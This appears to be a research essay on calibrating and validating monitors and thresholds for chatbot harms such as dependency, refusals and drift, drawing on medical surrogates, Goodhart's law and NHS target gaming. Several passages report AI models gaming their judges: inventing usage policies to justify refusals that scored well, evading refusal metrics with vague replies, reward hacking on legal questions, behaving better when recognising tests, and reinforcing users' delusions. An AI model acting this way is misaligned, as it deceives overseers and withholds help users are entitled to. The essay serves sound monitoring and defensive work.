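where *ε* is the largest acceptable share of safe conversations with a false alarm. With 999 safe conversations and a target of 5%, at most 49 may raise an alarm. The guarantee covers the whole conversation, however many times the verifier checks it. It holds on average over possible calibration samples, and a stricter version of the method holds with a chosen level of confidence. Both require the labeled conversations to resemble the ones the monitor will meet in use, so the company has to recalibrate when its traffic or model changes.

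A company with 10 million conversations a day and a 5% false-alarm rate would get about 500,000 false alerts a day. That might be acceptable if each alert only starts a second automated check, but no human team could read them all. A rate of 0.01% would reduce that to about 1,000 a day, but under the formula, calibrating for it takes at least 9,999 safe conversations, none of which may raise an alarm.

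In the experiments, this single threshold kept false alarms near or below the target, performed about as well as more complex methods, and raised alarms earlier. On mathematics problems, it detected the monitored models' mistakes about halfway through the answer on average.

The share of unsafe outputs that the monitor caught depended mainly on the verifier. The monitor caught nearly all the harmful replies in one dataset when it used a verifier trained for that dataset. When it used a general safety model on conversations in which testers tried to provoke harmful replies, the share leveled off below 80%. In the mathematics test, a dedicated verifier caught more than 90% of one model's wrong answers at a false-alarm rate of about 30%, while the model's own confidence in its words, which takes less computation to measure, caught about half. If a verifier misses too many harmful conversations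 at the alert rate that reviewers can handle, moving the threshold to catch more will produce more alerts than they can review, so the company needs a better verifier or more reviewers.

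## Checking metrics and thresholds against real harm

A hospital can find out whether a sepsis alert was right by seeing whether the patient developed sepsis. A company whose dependency metric raises an alarm can confirm that the flagged conversations fit its definition of attachment, but this doesn't show that anyone is worse off. Whether a metric deserves a threshold depends on three separate questions:

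| Question | Usual name | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the metric measure what it names? | Construct validity | Agreement with other measures of the same thing, and less agreement with measures of different things |
| Does it move with harm? | Predictive validity | Later outcomes of people with high and low values |
| Does lowering it lower harm? | Validity as a surrogate | Experiments that change the metric and also record the harm |

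A metric that correlates with harm is good enough to start an investigation. Before a company claims that a mitigation worked because the metric fell, it also needs experiments that measured the harm itself.

### The CAST trial

Medicine has an example of what can happen without such experiments. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome patients care about, often because it changes sooner. After a heart attack, people who have extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress these beats, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in the late 1980s. It compared the drugs with a placebo only in patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the drugs looked highly effective by the surrogate measure.

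Two of the drugs raised the death rate. According to NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients who received encainide or flecainide had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 who received a placebo. The death rates were 8.3% and 3.5%, a difference of one extra death for about every 21 patients treated. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on the placebo.

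Fainting and other nonfatal events were about equally common in both groups, so anyone watching only those would have seen no reason to stop the trial. AI companies may be tempted to track only mild harms, because severe ones are too rare to count. A release could still cause more crises while mild distress stays the same.

*Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* lists other failures. Fluoride treatment for osteoporosis, for example, increased bone density but also increased fractures. Blood pressure has a much better record. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* cites an analysis of 123 trials with 613,815 participants, in which larger reductions in blood pressure brought proportionally larger reductions in strokes and heart failure. Its companion, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols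 (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, says a surrogate should be strongly associated with the outcome in individuals, and that a treatment's effect on the surrogate should correlate strongly with its effect on the outcome across trials. Extra heartbeats met the first condition, but suppressing them with these drugs did not save lives.

### What dependency metrics measure

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of emotional reliance in 2025. In one of them, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran 25 automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations without any person reading them. The classifiers were prompts that asked a language model to look for cues such as loneliness, affection or possible dependence. The researchers also surveyed more than 4,000 users and could compare survey answers with classifier results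 for about 400 of them. Users who said they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often.

This supports construct validity only modestly, because the 400 respondents chose to answer a pop-up survey, and a person can think of a chatbot as a friend without depending on it.

The other study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomized trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the trial, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). The four outcomes, all self-reported in questionnaires, were loneliness, socializing with other people, emotional dependence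 on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

Those questionnaires may not capture what people mean by dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25, 74 of whom described themselves as dependent on AI chatbots. Participants also answered items from several existing scales, including the two the trial used to measure emotional dependence and problematic use. The 74 scored higher than the others on several items, but their overall scores were still on the "disagree" side of every dependence scale. Their median response to a statement that they were emotionally dependent was the lowest possible, the same as for everyone else.

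These young adults described dependence as constant use, a drive to save effort, and handing over their learning, decisions and feelings to a chatbot. Only five of the 74 reported using chatbots for companionship. So the scales may correctly show that most of the group had little emotional attachment to chatbots, but these people may still depend on chatbots in a way that harms them. A company has to decide which kind of dependence its metric should measure. It also shouldn't assume that the midpoint of a scale is a sensible threshold, because a cut-off there would probably miss most people who call themselves dependent.

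Self-described dependence is also doubtful as a standard because it correlated as strongly with interest in using chatbots in daily life as with needing them to be always available (0.50 for both). A metric that rises as much with enthusiasm as with need may trigger an alarm because the product has become more useful. Frequency of use had a correlation of 0.53 with self-described dependence, while session length did not clearly distinguish the two groups. Frequency therefore seems a better candidate for a supporting metric than session length, although it could also reflect enthusiasm.

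### Whether dependency metrics move with harm

In the trial, people who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, socialized less and reported more dependence and problematic use, after allowing for their earlier scores. The relationships were weak. Phang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.22 between total use and the change in socializing, so use accounted for about 5% of the variation in that change.

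The researchers randomized the type of chatbot and conversation, but not how long people used the chatbot. Participants who socialized less at the start went on to use it slightly more, so the relationship may exist partly because isolation leads to more use. The study also had no group without a chatbot. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of use, so they had no baseline scores. Average emotional dependence was then 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the study provides little information about severe cases.

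The trial also suggests that a metric based on emotional language could miss some of the people it is meant to find. In exploratory analyses, Fang and colleagues linked high dependence to heavy use with little emotional content, for non-personal purposes such as advice and explanations. This fits what the young adults told Milton and colleagues. A company could add a measure of how often users ask the chatbot to make everyday decisions for them.

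Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for consequences in the conversations themselves. Their study, *Who's in Charge?*, was led by an Anthropic researcher and covered 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It counts people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically theirs, or their actions conflict with their values. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for their potential to cause each of these effects. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the effects, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

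More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a judge that rated every conversation "mild" would also exceed 95% if fewer than 5% of the test cases were severe.

The researchers then searched for signs that disempowerment had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. These signs were more common in conversations with higher ratings for attachment and dependency, which is some evidence that those ratings predict harm. But the same model identified the signs and assigned the ratings from the same transcript, so a single misreading could produce both a false sign of harm and a higher rating.

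The study also looked at each conversation in isolation and did not follow up with anyone. If someone lost a friend by following Claude's advice and never mentioned it, the study would not count the harm. Sharma and colleagues therefore consider their figures a likely lower bound.

User satisfaction can't substitute for evidence of harm. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only where there were signs of distorted actions or value judgments, which often included expressions of regret. Users can give low ratings when they recognize a harm, but they may rate a misleading answer highly because they don't realize it misled them.

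### Whether lowering a dependency metric would help

The trial's randomized conditions offer a small test of the dependency classifiers as surrogates for harm. People assigned to personal conversations triggered the emotional classifiers more than the other groups, as expected from the topics. But for the same amount of use, they reported slightly less emotional dependence and slightly more loneliness than people in open-ended conversations. Text conversations, however, triggered the classifiers more than voice conversations did, and people who used text also reported more dependence.

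These differences in dependence were at most about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and the benefit of personal conversations faded with longer daily use. They are still a reason for caution, because telling a model to steer users away from personal topics would almost certainly lower a company's dependency metric but might not reduce dependence.

A company can test its metric more directly by treating each randomized rollout as a trial. It measures how much release *j* changed the metric, Δ*M*, and surveys both groups of users to measure how much the release changed harm, Δ*H*. It then fits a line across releases:

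$$\Delta H_j = a + b\,\Delta M_j + \varepsilon_j$$

If *b* is near zero, a release that moves the metric is no more likely than other releases to have changed the amount of harm. Estimating *b* precisely takes many releases. A year of monthly releases would give only a rough estimate, since with 12 releases and an observed correlation of 0.7, the 95% interval for the true correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.9.

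### Refusal rate and general drift

None of these studies tested whether a change in refusal rate or general drift predicts harm to users, and the link may be weaker than it is for dependency. Refusing a harmless request is itself a failure, so a company can count these refusals directly, without a surrogate. It is less clear how much harm each one does. Someone who wants a recipe can look elsewhere, but a refusal could hurt a person in distress. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) cites research on the distress that abrupt refusals cause.

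The share of harmful requests that a model answers can fall while the danger grows. Suppose a test set has 1,000 requests for mildly harmful help and 10 for help with weapons. The old model answers 100 of the mild requests and none about weapons. The new model answers 50 of the mild requests and 2 about weapons. The share of harmful requests answered falls from 9.9% to 5.1%, but most people would consider the new model worse. A company should therefore set separate thresholds by severity and have experts judge whether an answer would have helped someone do harm.

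Drift can rise when a model improves. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues held 56 conversations of 20 turns with two ChatGPT models, using another language model to play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. In the ordinary chat interface, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behavior per turn as GPT-5, including flattery and reinforcement of delusions. A drift metric sensitive to such behavior would have risen sharply when users moved to GPT-5, despite the improvement. The study included no real users, so it can't show how much harm the improvement prevented.

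Kirgis and colleagues also found that one model's behavior reversed completely between tests two months apart. Evidence linking a metric to harm may therefore go out of date even when the model's name stays the same.

### Replaying past incidents and quiet periods

The easiest way to validate a threshold is to test it on the company's past data. Staff list the known incidents and the periods with no known harm, then calculate when the rule would have raised an alarm, using only the data available on each day. The evidence for an incident should come from outside the metric, for example from support tickets or clinicians' reviews. If staff found an incident because the metric rose, the fact that the rule detects it is weak evidence that the rule works. They should also set aside some incidents while choosing the threshold and test it on those afterward, because a threshold tuned to catch particular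 incidents will catch them even if it misses others.

If the rule detects all *n* incidents, the lower end of the exact 95% interval for its sensitivity is

$$\text{lower limit} = 0.025^{1/n}$$

The table gives the interval for this case and for a single miss.

| Incidents replayed | All detected | All but one detected |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% to 100% | 28% to 99% |
| 10 | 69% to 100% | 56% to 100% |
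| 20 | 83% to 100% | 75% to 100% |
| 50 | 93% to 100% | 89% to 100% |

A rule that catches five incidents out of five could still miss about half of all incidents, because a rule that poor would catch five in a row about one time in 32. To show that a rule catches at least 95% of incidents, a company would need 72 incidents without a miss.

Even these intervals are optimistic, because they are calculated as if the incidents were independent and typical. People are more likely to notice large incidents, so the rule will probably do worse on incidents that nobody noticed. Two updates that went wrong for the same reason also provide less evidence than two unrelated failures. A company can test a new metric on an old incident only if it kept the conversations. For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI would have to label old conversations for sycophancy, since it had no sycophancy metric at the time.

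Quiet periods provide more data, but even a long one leaves the false-alarm rate uncertain. If a daily rule raises no alarm in 365 quiet days, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as one every 99 days. Quiet periods may also contain undetected harm, so staff should investigate any alarm the replay produces during those periods before calling it false.

### Injecting known faults

Real incidents are scarce, so a company can create artificial ones. The simplest method is to add flagged users to a copy of the data, which tests the chart. In a fuller test, staff use a system prompt to make a model clingy or flattering, run it with simulated users, and mix the conversations into the sample that the judge labels. This also tests the judge. The faulty model should never reach real users. The people on call shouldn't know which alarms are drills, but someone else must know, or a drill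 could lead to a real rollback.

Injected faults can also show how detection depends on the size of the problem. Suppose a company labels 100,000 users a week without error, the usual attachment rate is 0.15%, and the chart has three-sigma limits. The chance of an alarm in the first week is about 31% if the rate rises to 0.18%, and 83% if it rises to 0.20%. A claim of 80% sensitivity therefore means little without the size of the change it refers to. If a rule detects 80 of 100 injected faults of one size, the 95% interval for its sensitivity to faults of that size is 71% to 87%, far narrower than any replay of real incidents is likely to give.

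Artificial faults can be too easy to detect or different from real ones. In tests by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the developer interface as in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 showed more in ChatGPT. Injected conversations should therefore go through the product people use. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, which has become more common, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most importantly, detecting injected attachment shows that a company can measure attachment, but not whether attached users come to harm.

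### Following up flagged and unflagged users

To learn that, the company has to ask people. It can invite random samples of flagged and unflagged users to join a study, and ask for their consent to link their answers to their conversations. The interviewers shouldn't know who was flagged. Besides giving questionnaires about loneliness and dependence, they should ask about concrete events, such as missed work, lost friendships, treatment for a crisis or stopped medication. They should repeat the questions some months later.

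The unflagged sample is essential for estimating sensitivity. If *f* is the share of users flagged, and *h*_F and *h*_U are the shares of flagged and unflagged users who come to harm, then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{f\,h_F}{f\,h_F + (1-f)\,h_U}$$

Suppose the judge flags 0.22% of users, as in the earlier example. The company follows 500 flagged users, of whom 150 (30%) come to serious harm, and 2,000 unflagged users, of whom 20 (1%) do. Flagged users are 30 times as likely to come to serious harm, so the flag is a good way to find people who need help. But in a million users, 660 flagged users and about 9,980 unflagged users would come to serious harm, so the flag would identify only 6% of those harmed (its sensitivity). Uncertainty about the harm rate among unflagged users alone makes the plausible range for sensitivity about 4% to 10%.

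Some of those unflagged people would have had the same troubles without a chatbot, so the metric's sensitivity to harm that the chatbot causes may be higher. The example still shows that a high risk among flagged users doesn't mean the metric covers most of the harm.

### Why harm is hard to confirm

Severe outcomes may be too rare to appear in a follow-up study, just as rare drug reactions often don't appear in trials. The company can instead start from confirmed cases and check whether the metric flagged those people beforehand more often than it flagged similar users with no known harm. Even this may take years to produce enough cases. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. For a company, a reasonable compromise is a provisional threshold that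 triggers a low-burden response, with a fixed date for reviewing the evidence.

Harm also takes time to appear, and both reports on the OpenAI and MIT trial acknowledge that 28 days may have been too short. The model may be replaced before a longer follow-up ends, so it makes more sense to keep the metric's definition fixed and validate it across several models than to start again with each release.

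Good privacy protections can prevent anyone from checking what happened to a particular person. This was true when Phang and colleagues kept only the classifiers' labels from ordinary users' conversations, and when Anthropic's researchers saw summaries of groups of conversations instead of raw transcripts. Researchers can follow up with a panel of volunteers, but the most dependent users may not volunteer or may drop out. More than 60% of the people recruited for the trial did not complete it.

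Many flagged users will have been unwell before they used the chatbot. In the trial, people's loneliness at the start strongly predicted their loneliness at the end. Comparing flagged and unflagged users therefore can't show how much harm the chatbot caused. Comparing users randomly assigned to different releases can at least show whether one model causes more harm than another, because each group will contain about the same share of people who were already unwell.

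Before-and-after comparisons can also be distorted by regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. It probably explains some of the change in the trial, where high starting scores tended to fall and low ones tended to rise for all four outcomes. If a company flags people in their worst week, sends them a suggestion to take a break and finds them better a month later, the suggestion may have had no effect. To find out whether it helped, the company needs to compare them with a randomly chosen group of flagged users who didn't receive it.

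Finally, preventing harm can make a correct alarm look false. Suppose 40 of 100 alarms concern changes that would have harmed users, and staff prevent the harm in 30 of those cases. Harm then follows only 10 alarms, so reviewers who count only actual harm would calculate a positive predictive value of 10% instead of 40% and might recommend a higher threshold. To avoid this, investigators should record whether they found a real fault before anyone fixed it. Teams can also avoid the problem by running a new rule without alerting staff, provided that existing safeguards stay in place and staff still act on any severe harm they learn of.

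## How acting on a metric makes it less reliable

A metric may predict harm well when a company first checks it, then stop doing so once people act on it. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials try to use it for control. In the popular version of Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

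Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Why the metric stops tracking the goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the best score also selects for lucky errors | A team picks the candidate release with the lowest dependency rate, which is partly low by chance |
| Extremal | The relationship holds in the usual range but fails at extreme values | Low drift usually means few new faults, but a release with zero drift still refuses every harmless request that the old one refused |
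| Causal | Someone changes the metric in a way that doesn't affect the goal | The chatbot changes the subject when users express affection, so the judge flags fewer users, but they rely on it as much as before |
| Adversarial | People with other goals manipulate the metric | A team that wants to launch trains the model to give vague replies, which the judge doesn't count as refusals |

The drugs in the CAST trial are a medical example of the causal mechanism, since they suppressed extra heartbeats without preventing deaths.

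The regressional mechanism needs no bad intentions. Suppose a team trains ten candidate models, all with a true attachment rate of 0.15%, and measures each on 10,000 users. The lowest of the ten measured rates will be about 0.09% on average, so the winner will seem almost 40% better than the others when it is no better at all. If the candidates do differ, and both their true rates *G* and the measurement errors are normally distributed, the expected true rate of a candidate with measured rate *M* is

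$$E[G \mid M] = \bar{G} + \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,(M - \bar{G})$$

where *Ḡ* is the average true rate, *σ*_G the standard deviation of the true rates and *σ*ₑ that of the errors. If the two standard deviations are equal, only half of the winner's apparent advantage is real. Measuring the winner again on new users removes this bias.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional mechanism doesn't seem to be what the original law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category. The first objection matters in practice because a new sample corrects for luck, but not for a team that has learned how to get around the judge.

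Optimizing a flawed metric can be useless or harmful. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between the metric and the goal is distributed. Harm is more likely when the distribution has a long tail, with very large gaps occurring more often than in a normal distribution. A judge that is slightly wrong about most replies may therefore be safer to optimize against than one that is nearly always right but occasionally gives a terrible reply a top score.

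### Waiting-time targets in English hospitals

Some of the best evidence on gaming comes from England's National Health Service. From 2001, the government published a star rating for each health care organization, based largely on targets, and managers who missed the targets risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compared the reported results with other evidence.

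The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. Officially, 96% of patients were seen within four hours in 2004–05, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they were. Errors in patients' memories may explain some of that gap, but investigators also documented several kinds of gaming. Hospitals brought in extra staff and canceled operations during the weeks when performance counted. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. To meet a separate target for getting patients into a bed, staff put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

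Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Investigators found that staff in a third of the services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit. When times are recorded honestly, the number of calls falls unevenly past eight minutes, but the corrected times had a spike at eight minutes and few calls just after it.

Emergency departments had a milder version of this pattern, which economists call bunching. At 15 hospital trusts (the organizations that run public hospitals), the share of patients who left in the last 20 minutes before the four-hour limit rose from 4.7% in 2003 to 8.4% in 2006. Among elderly patients, the share rose from 7.4% to 17.3%.

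In the worst case Bevan and Hood report, a hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

A target can do more good than harm even when people game it. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied 24.7 million emergency visits from 2011 to 2013 and found a very large spike in visits ending just before the four-hour target. They estimated that the target shortened visits by 21 minutes for the patients it affected and reduced their deaths within 30 days by 14%. The estimate assumes that these patients were similar to others who would have waited more than four hours, and checks on characteristics such as age supported this. The target also led doctors to order more tests and admit more patients, some apparently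 just to meet it. An AI company should treat bunching near a threshold as evidence that people have responded to it, and then find out what they did.

More recent incentives have had similar effects at some hospitals. NHS England offered trusts a share of £150 million for good emergency performance in 2024–25, and based some of the awards on March 2025 alone. *Capital Incentive Schemes* (Boothman, Pinedo and Boyle, 2025), an analysis for the Royal College of Emergency Medicine, describes a trust that saw 67.1% of patients within four hours in February and 88.4% in March, then had the steepest decline of the trusts that had climbed into the top ten. Nationally, the changes may have been just normal variation. A company that judges a release on one announced week encourages the same kind of temporary effort.

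### Training a model on the judge that monitors it

An AI company can also make a metric less reliable without anyone trying to cheat. If it trains a model to score well with the same judge that monitors the model in use, the model will tend to learn behavior that the judge mistakenly rates well.

In 2022 Gao and colleagues studied this with reward models, which are programs trained to score replies as people would. As training continued, the reward model's score kept rising while true quality first improved and then declined. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a later analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, which found that true quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on which replies the errors favor. A judge that gives every reply one point too many does no damage, because the ranking stays correct.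 But if it gives an extra point only to replies with a warm tone, training will produce warmth whether or not the replies are any better.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) give a recent example in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold standard" and used its ratings to train smaller judges. They then trained other models to score well with the smaller judges and had gpt-oss-120b grade the results. When the smaller judges gave scores without reasoning first, the familiar pattern appeared, in which their scores rose while those from gpt-oss-120b began to fall.

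When the smaller judges reasoned before scoring, the trained models also scored higher with the gold-standard judge, but they did so by using a trick. They refused the request, invented a usage policy that it supposedly broke, and added an assessment calling the refusal appropriate. Using this trick, a small Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. The gold-standard judge's instructions already included a rule and formatting safeguards meant to stop such tricks.

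A company could easily miss this weakness when it validates a judge. After training, the two kinds of judge differed much less in their agreement with the gold standard on ordinary replies, but they had very different effects on the models trained with them. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a related problem, in which one judge's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with a stronger judge's across all replies, but only 0.54 among replies to the same prompt. Training depends on the second comparison because it usually generates several replies to a prompt and reinforces the best.

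Monitoring can also affect training indirectly. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) points out that developers turn misbehavior they catch in deployed models into new evaluations and work to improve the scores. This is a sensible way to fix faults, but it favors misbehavior the monitor doesn't catch. In the GPT-4o update, users' thumbs-up ratings were both a training reward and part of the evidence for launching, so good ratings in the A/B test were weaker evidence than they seemed.

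### Tuning, redefinition and recognized tests

A threshold becomes less reliable when staff repeatedly try to pass it. Suppose a release raises the attachment rate by exactly 0.03 percentage points, the margin in the earlier rollout example. The test will wrongly pass it 5% of the time. If the team makes small changes that don't affect attachment and repeats the test on new users each time, the chance of at least one pass exceeds 50% after 14 attempts. Each attempt may look like an honest effort to improve the release, so the company has to record how many there were.

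Targets can also give those who are already doing better a reason to let performance slip to the required level, as Bevan and Hood describe. A team whose model adds no attachment might use the 0.03-point margin to make the chatbot more engaging. Tightening the threshold after every good result creates the opposite problem, known as the ratchet effect. Soviet managers, whose next target depended on their last result, learned to exceed the plan, but only slightly. A company that makes each release's result the standard for the next gives its teams a similar reason to hold improvements back.

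Changing the definition takes even less effort. Under the 2025 hospital scheme, some trusts could combine visits to units for less serious cases with visits to their main emergency departments. This raised their reported performance with little change in the main departments, which the money was meant to improve. Suppose a dependency metric rises from 0.15% to 0.20% and triggers an alarm. Staff then decide to count users only after they show signs of dependency in two separate weeks, and the figure falls to 0.14%. The new definition may well be better, but comparing 0.14% with the old baseline of 0.15% would hide a rise of a third.

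A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test can also pass a threshold without behaving any better in ordinary use.

### How a refusal metric can improve while answers get worse

Refusal metrics are especially easy to distort because a model can avoid answering without refusing. The table shows two versions of a model that each receive 1,000 harmless requests.

| Reply | Old version | New version |
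|---|---|---|
| Explicit refusal | 40 | 20 |
| Evasive reply | 20 | 120 |
| Useful answer | 940 | 860 |
| Measured refusal rate | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Share without a useful answer | 6.0% | 14.0% |

If the judge counts evasive replies as compliance, the measured refusal rate halves even though the share of people who get no useful answer more than doubles.

*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) reports an extreme case of this from a small experiment. An 8-billion-parameter model was trained on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length, but none for being right. The reward rose steadily, while the share of replies with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 10.9% and accuracy on all questions fell from 50% to 7.2%. When the model did answer, it was right about 66% of the time, but it answered in only about 35 replies. Replies had a length limit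 and the longer ones were cut off before the final answer, so the model may not have learned to avoid committing to one. Either way, a judge that looked only for explicit refusals would probably have counted most of the replies without an answer as compliance.

Evasion also undermines the usual remedy of tracking both kinds of refusal error. A model that replies vaguely to everything refuses no harmless requests and answers no harmful ones, so it gets a perfect score on both metrics. A better metric for harmless requests is the share that receive a useful answer. For harmful requests, the judge should read the whole reply, because a model can apologize first and then help anyway.

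### Defenses and what they cost

The most important defense is to keep the monitoring judge out of training. This means the company can't use what may be its best judge as a training signal, or show training teams the judge's verdicts on individual replies. Even then, a team that trains 20 candidates and releases the one the monitoring judge rates highest has optimized against that judge, though far less than if it had trained on the judge's ratings.

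A separate judge should also have different weaknesses from the judge used in training. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the gold-standard judge never scored the models during training, but the reasoning judges had learned from its written reasoning and may have picked up its weaknesses. OpenAI developed both the gold-standard judge and GPT-4.1, which was also fooled, so a judge from another developer might have been harder to fool.

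Improving the judge has limited benefit. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six rounds of work on a judge of code quality. Stricter definitions, score caps for known defects and extra verification steps did not get the judge past its performance ceiling. Making it write its reasons before its score raised its exact agreement with experts by 9.3 percentage points, but only to about 52%. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows overoptimization, but each round helps less than the one before.

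**Paired metrics** make it harder to improve one number at the expense of another. Emergency departments in England saw 74% of patients within four hours in 2024–25, up from 72% the year before, but the share who waited at least 12 hours rose by half a percentage point. Boothman and colleagues recommend making any reward for the four-hour figure conditional on the 12-hour one. A company could pair its dependency metric with a survey of whether lonely users feel supported, so that a cold or dismissive model isn't mistaken for a safe one. It could also pair a drift metric with a count of the known faults a release has fixed. Each added metric needs its own labels and produces its own false alarms. Pairing also gives little protection if the same judge measures both metrics, since a single trick may improve both.

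Random human audits can find tricks that nobody thought to measure. If reviewers read 200 randomly chosen replies a week and 2% of all replies use some new kind of evasion, they have a 98% chance of seeing at least one example. If only 0.1% do, the chance falls to 18%, so audits are much better at catching common tricks than rare ones. Reviewers should not know the judge's verdict or which model wrote the reply. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) followed this design with three human raters and 150 replies. The judge agreed with the raters almost as well as they agreed with one another, but it rated some kinds of reply as less harmful than they did. The researchers therefore relied on the judge to track changes over time, not to measure absolute levels.

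Undisclosed test items can show whether a model or a team has adapted to the known ones. The company writes 1,000 items and discloses a random half to its training teams. If a later model passes 98% of the disclosed items and 90% of the undisclosed ones, the difference is more than five standard errors, and the 90% is the better estimate of how the model will do on new requests of the same kind. The undisclosed half becomes less useful over time, because every decision based on it reveals a little about what passes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge whose tuning fitted it to its ten calibration cases instead of to human judgment in general. The company therefore has to keep paying for new items. Outsiders also can't check whether the undisclosed items are fair.

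A bunching test looks for the kind of spike that appeared in the ambulance data. The analyst sorts scores into narrow bins, fits a smooth curve to the bins well away from the threshold, and adds up the excess in the bins on the passing side:

$$B = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{passing side}} (c_j - \hat{c}_j)$$

Here *c*ⱼ is the number of cases in bin *j* and *ĉ*ⱼ is the number that the curve predicts. Suppose a judge flags replies that score 0.80 or more. If the curve predicts 3,000 replies between 0.78 and 0.80 and there are 4,500, the excess of 1,500 is far too large to be due to chance. The judge may, however, give certain scores more often than others, so the analyst should check whether the previous model's replies had the same spike.

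A company has far fewer releases than replies, so it can use a simpler test for releases. It counts how many results close to the limit fell on each side, including results for candidates it never released. If the limit had no influence, about half should pass, and nine or more of ten would pass by chance only about 1% of the time. An honest team that keeps fixing a model until it passes will also produce bunching on the passing side, so bunching can justify an audit but doesn't prove misconduct. Gruber and colleagues also checked for falsified records by examining the last digit of each waiting time, since invented or altered times tend to favor certain digits. They concluded that staff had probably miscoded less than 1% of records.

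The easiest of these defenses is to log every change to a metric's definition. Each entry should include the old and new definitions, the metric's value under both, and whether an alarm was open at the time. If an alarm is open, someone with no stake in the launch should have to approve the change. This will delay the correction of real mistakes in the definition, but reporting the metric under both definitions in the meantime limits the damage.

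### Publishing thresholds or keeping them private

The case for publishing thresholds is that it lets outsiders hold companies accountable. Outsiders could not judge the GPT-4o launch against a threshold they had never seen, and a company can loosen an unpublished threshold without them noticing.

Bevan and Hood argue for keeping some details of targets and their measurement private, because specifying them completely "almost invites" gaming. One of their examples is Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical method applied later to historical records would have identified him in 1988. But Shipman seemed able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion. Bevan and Hood argue that if he had known the threshold, he would probably have kept his patients' deaths below it, while the system cast suspicion on innocent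 doctors.

For an AI company, the strength of this argument depends on who would game the metric. The company's own staff are best placed to tune a release until it passes, and they will usually know the threshold whether or not it is public. Hiding it from outsiders would shield the company from criticism but wouldn't stop staff from gaming the metric. Some outsiders also have a motive to game it, though. Attackers who knew how many harmful requests would trigger an alarm could stay just below that number. If a company announced that a certain number of dependency complaints would start a rollback, users who missed the old model could organize to send them.

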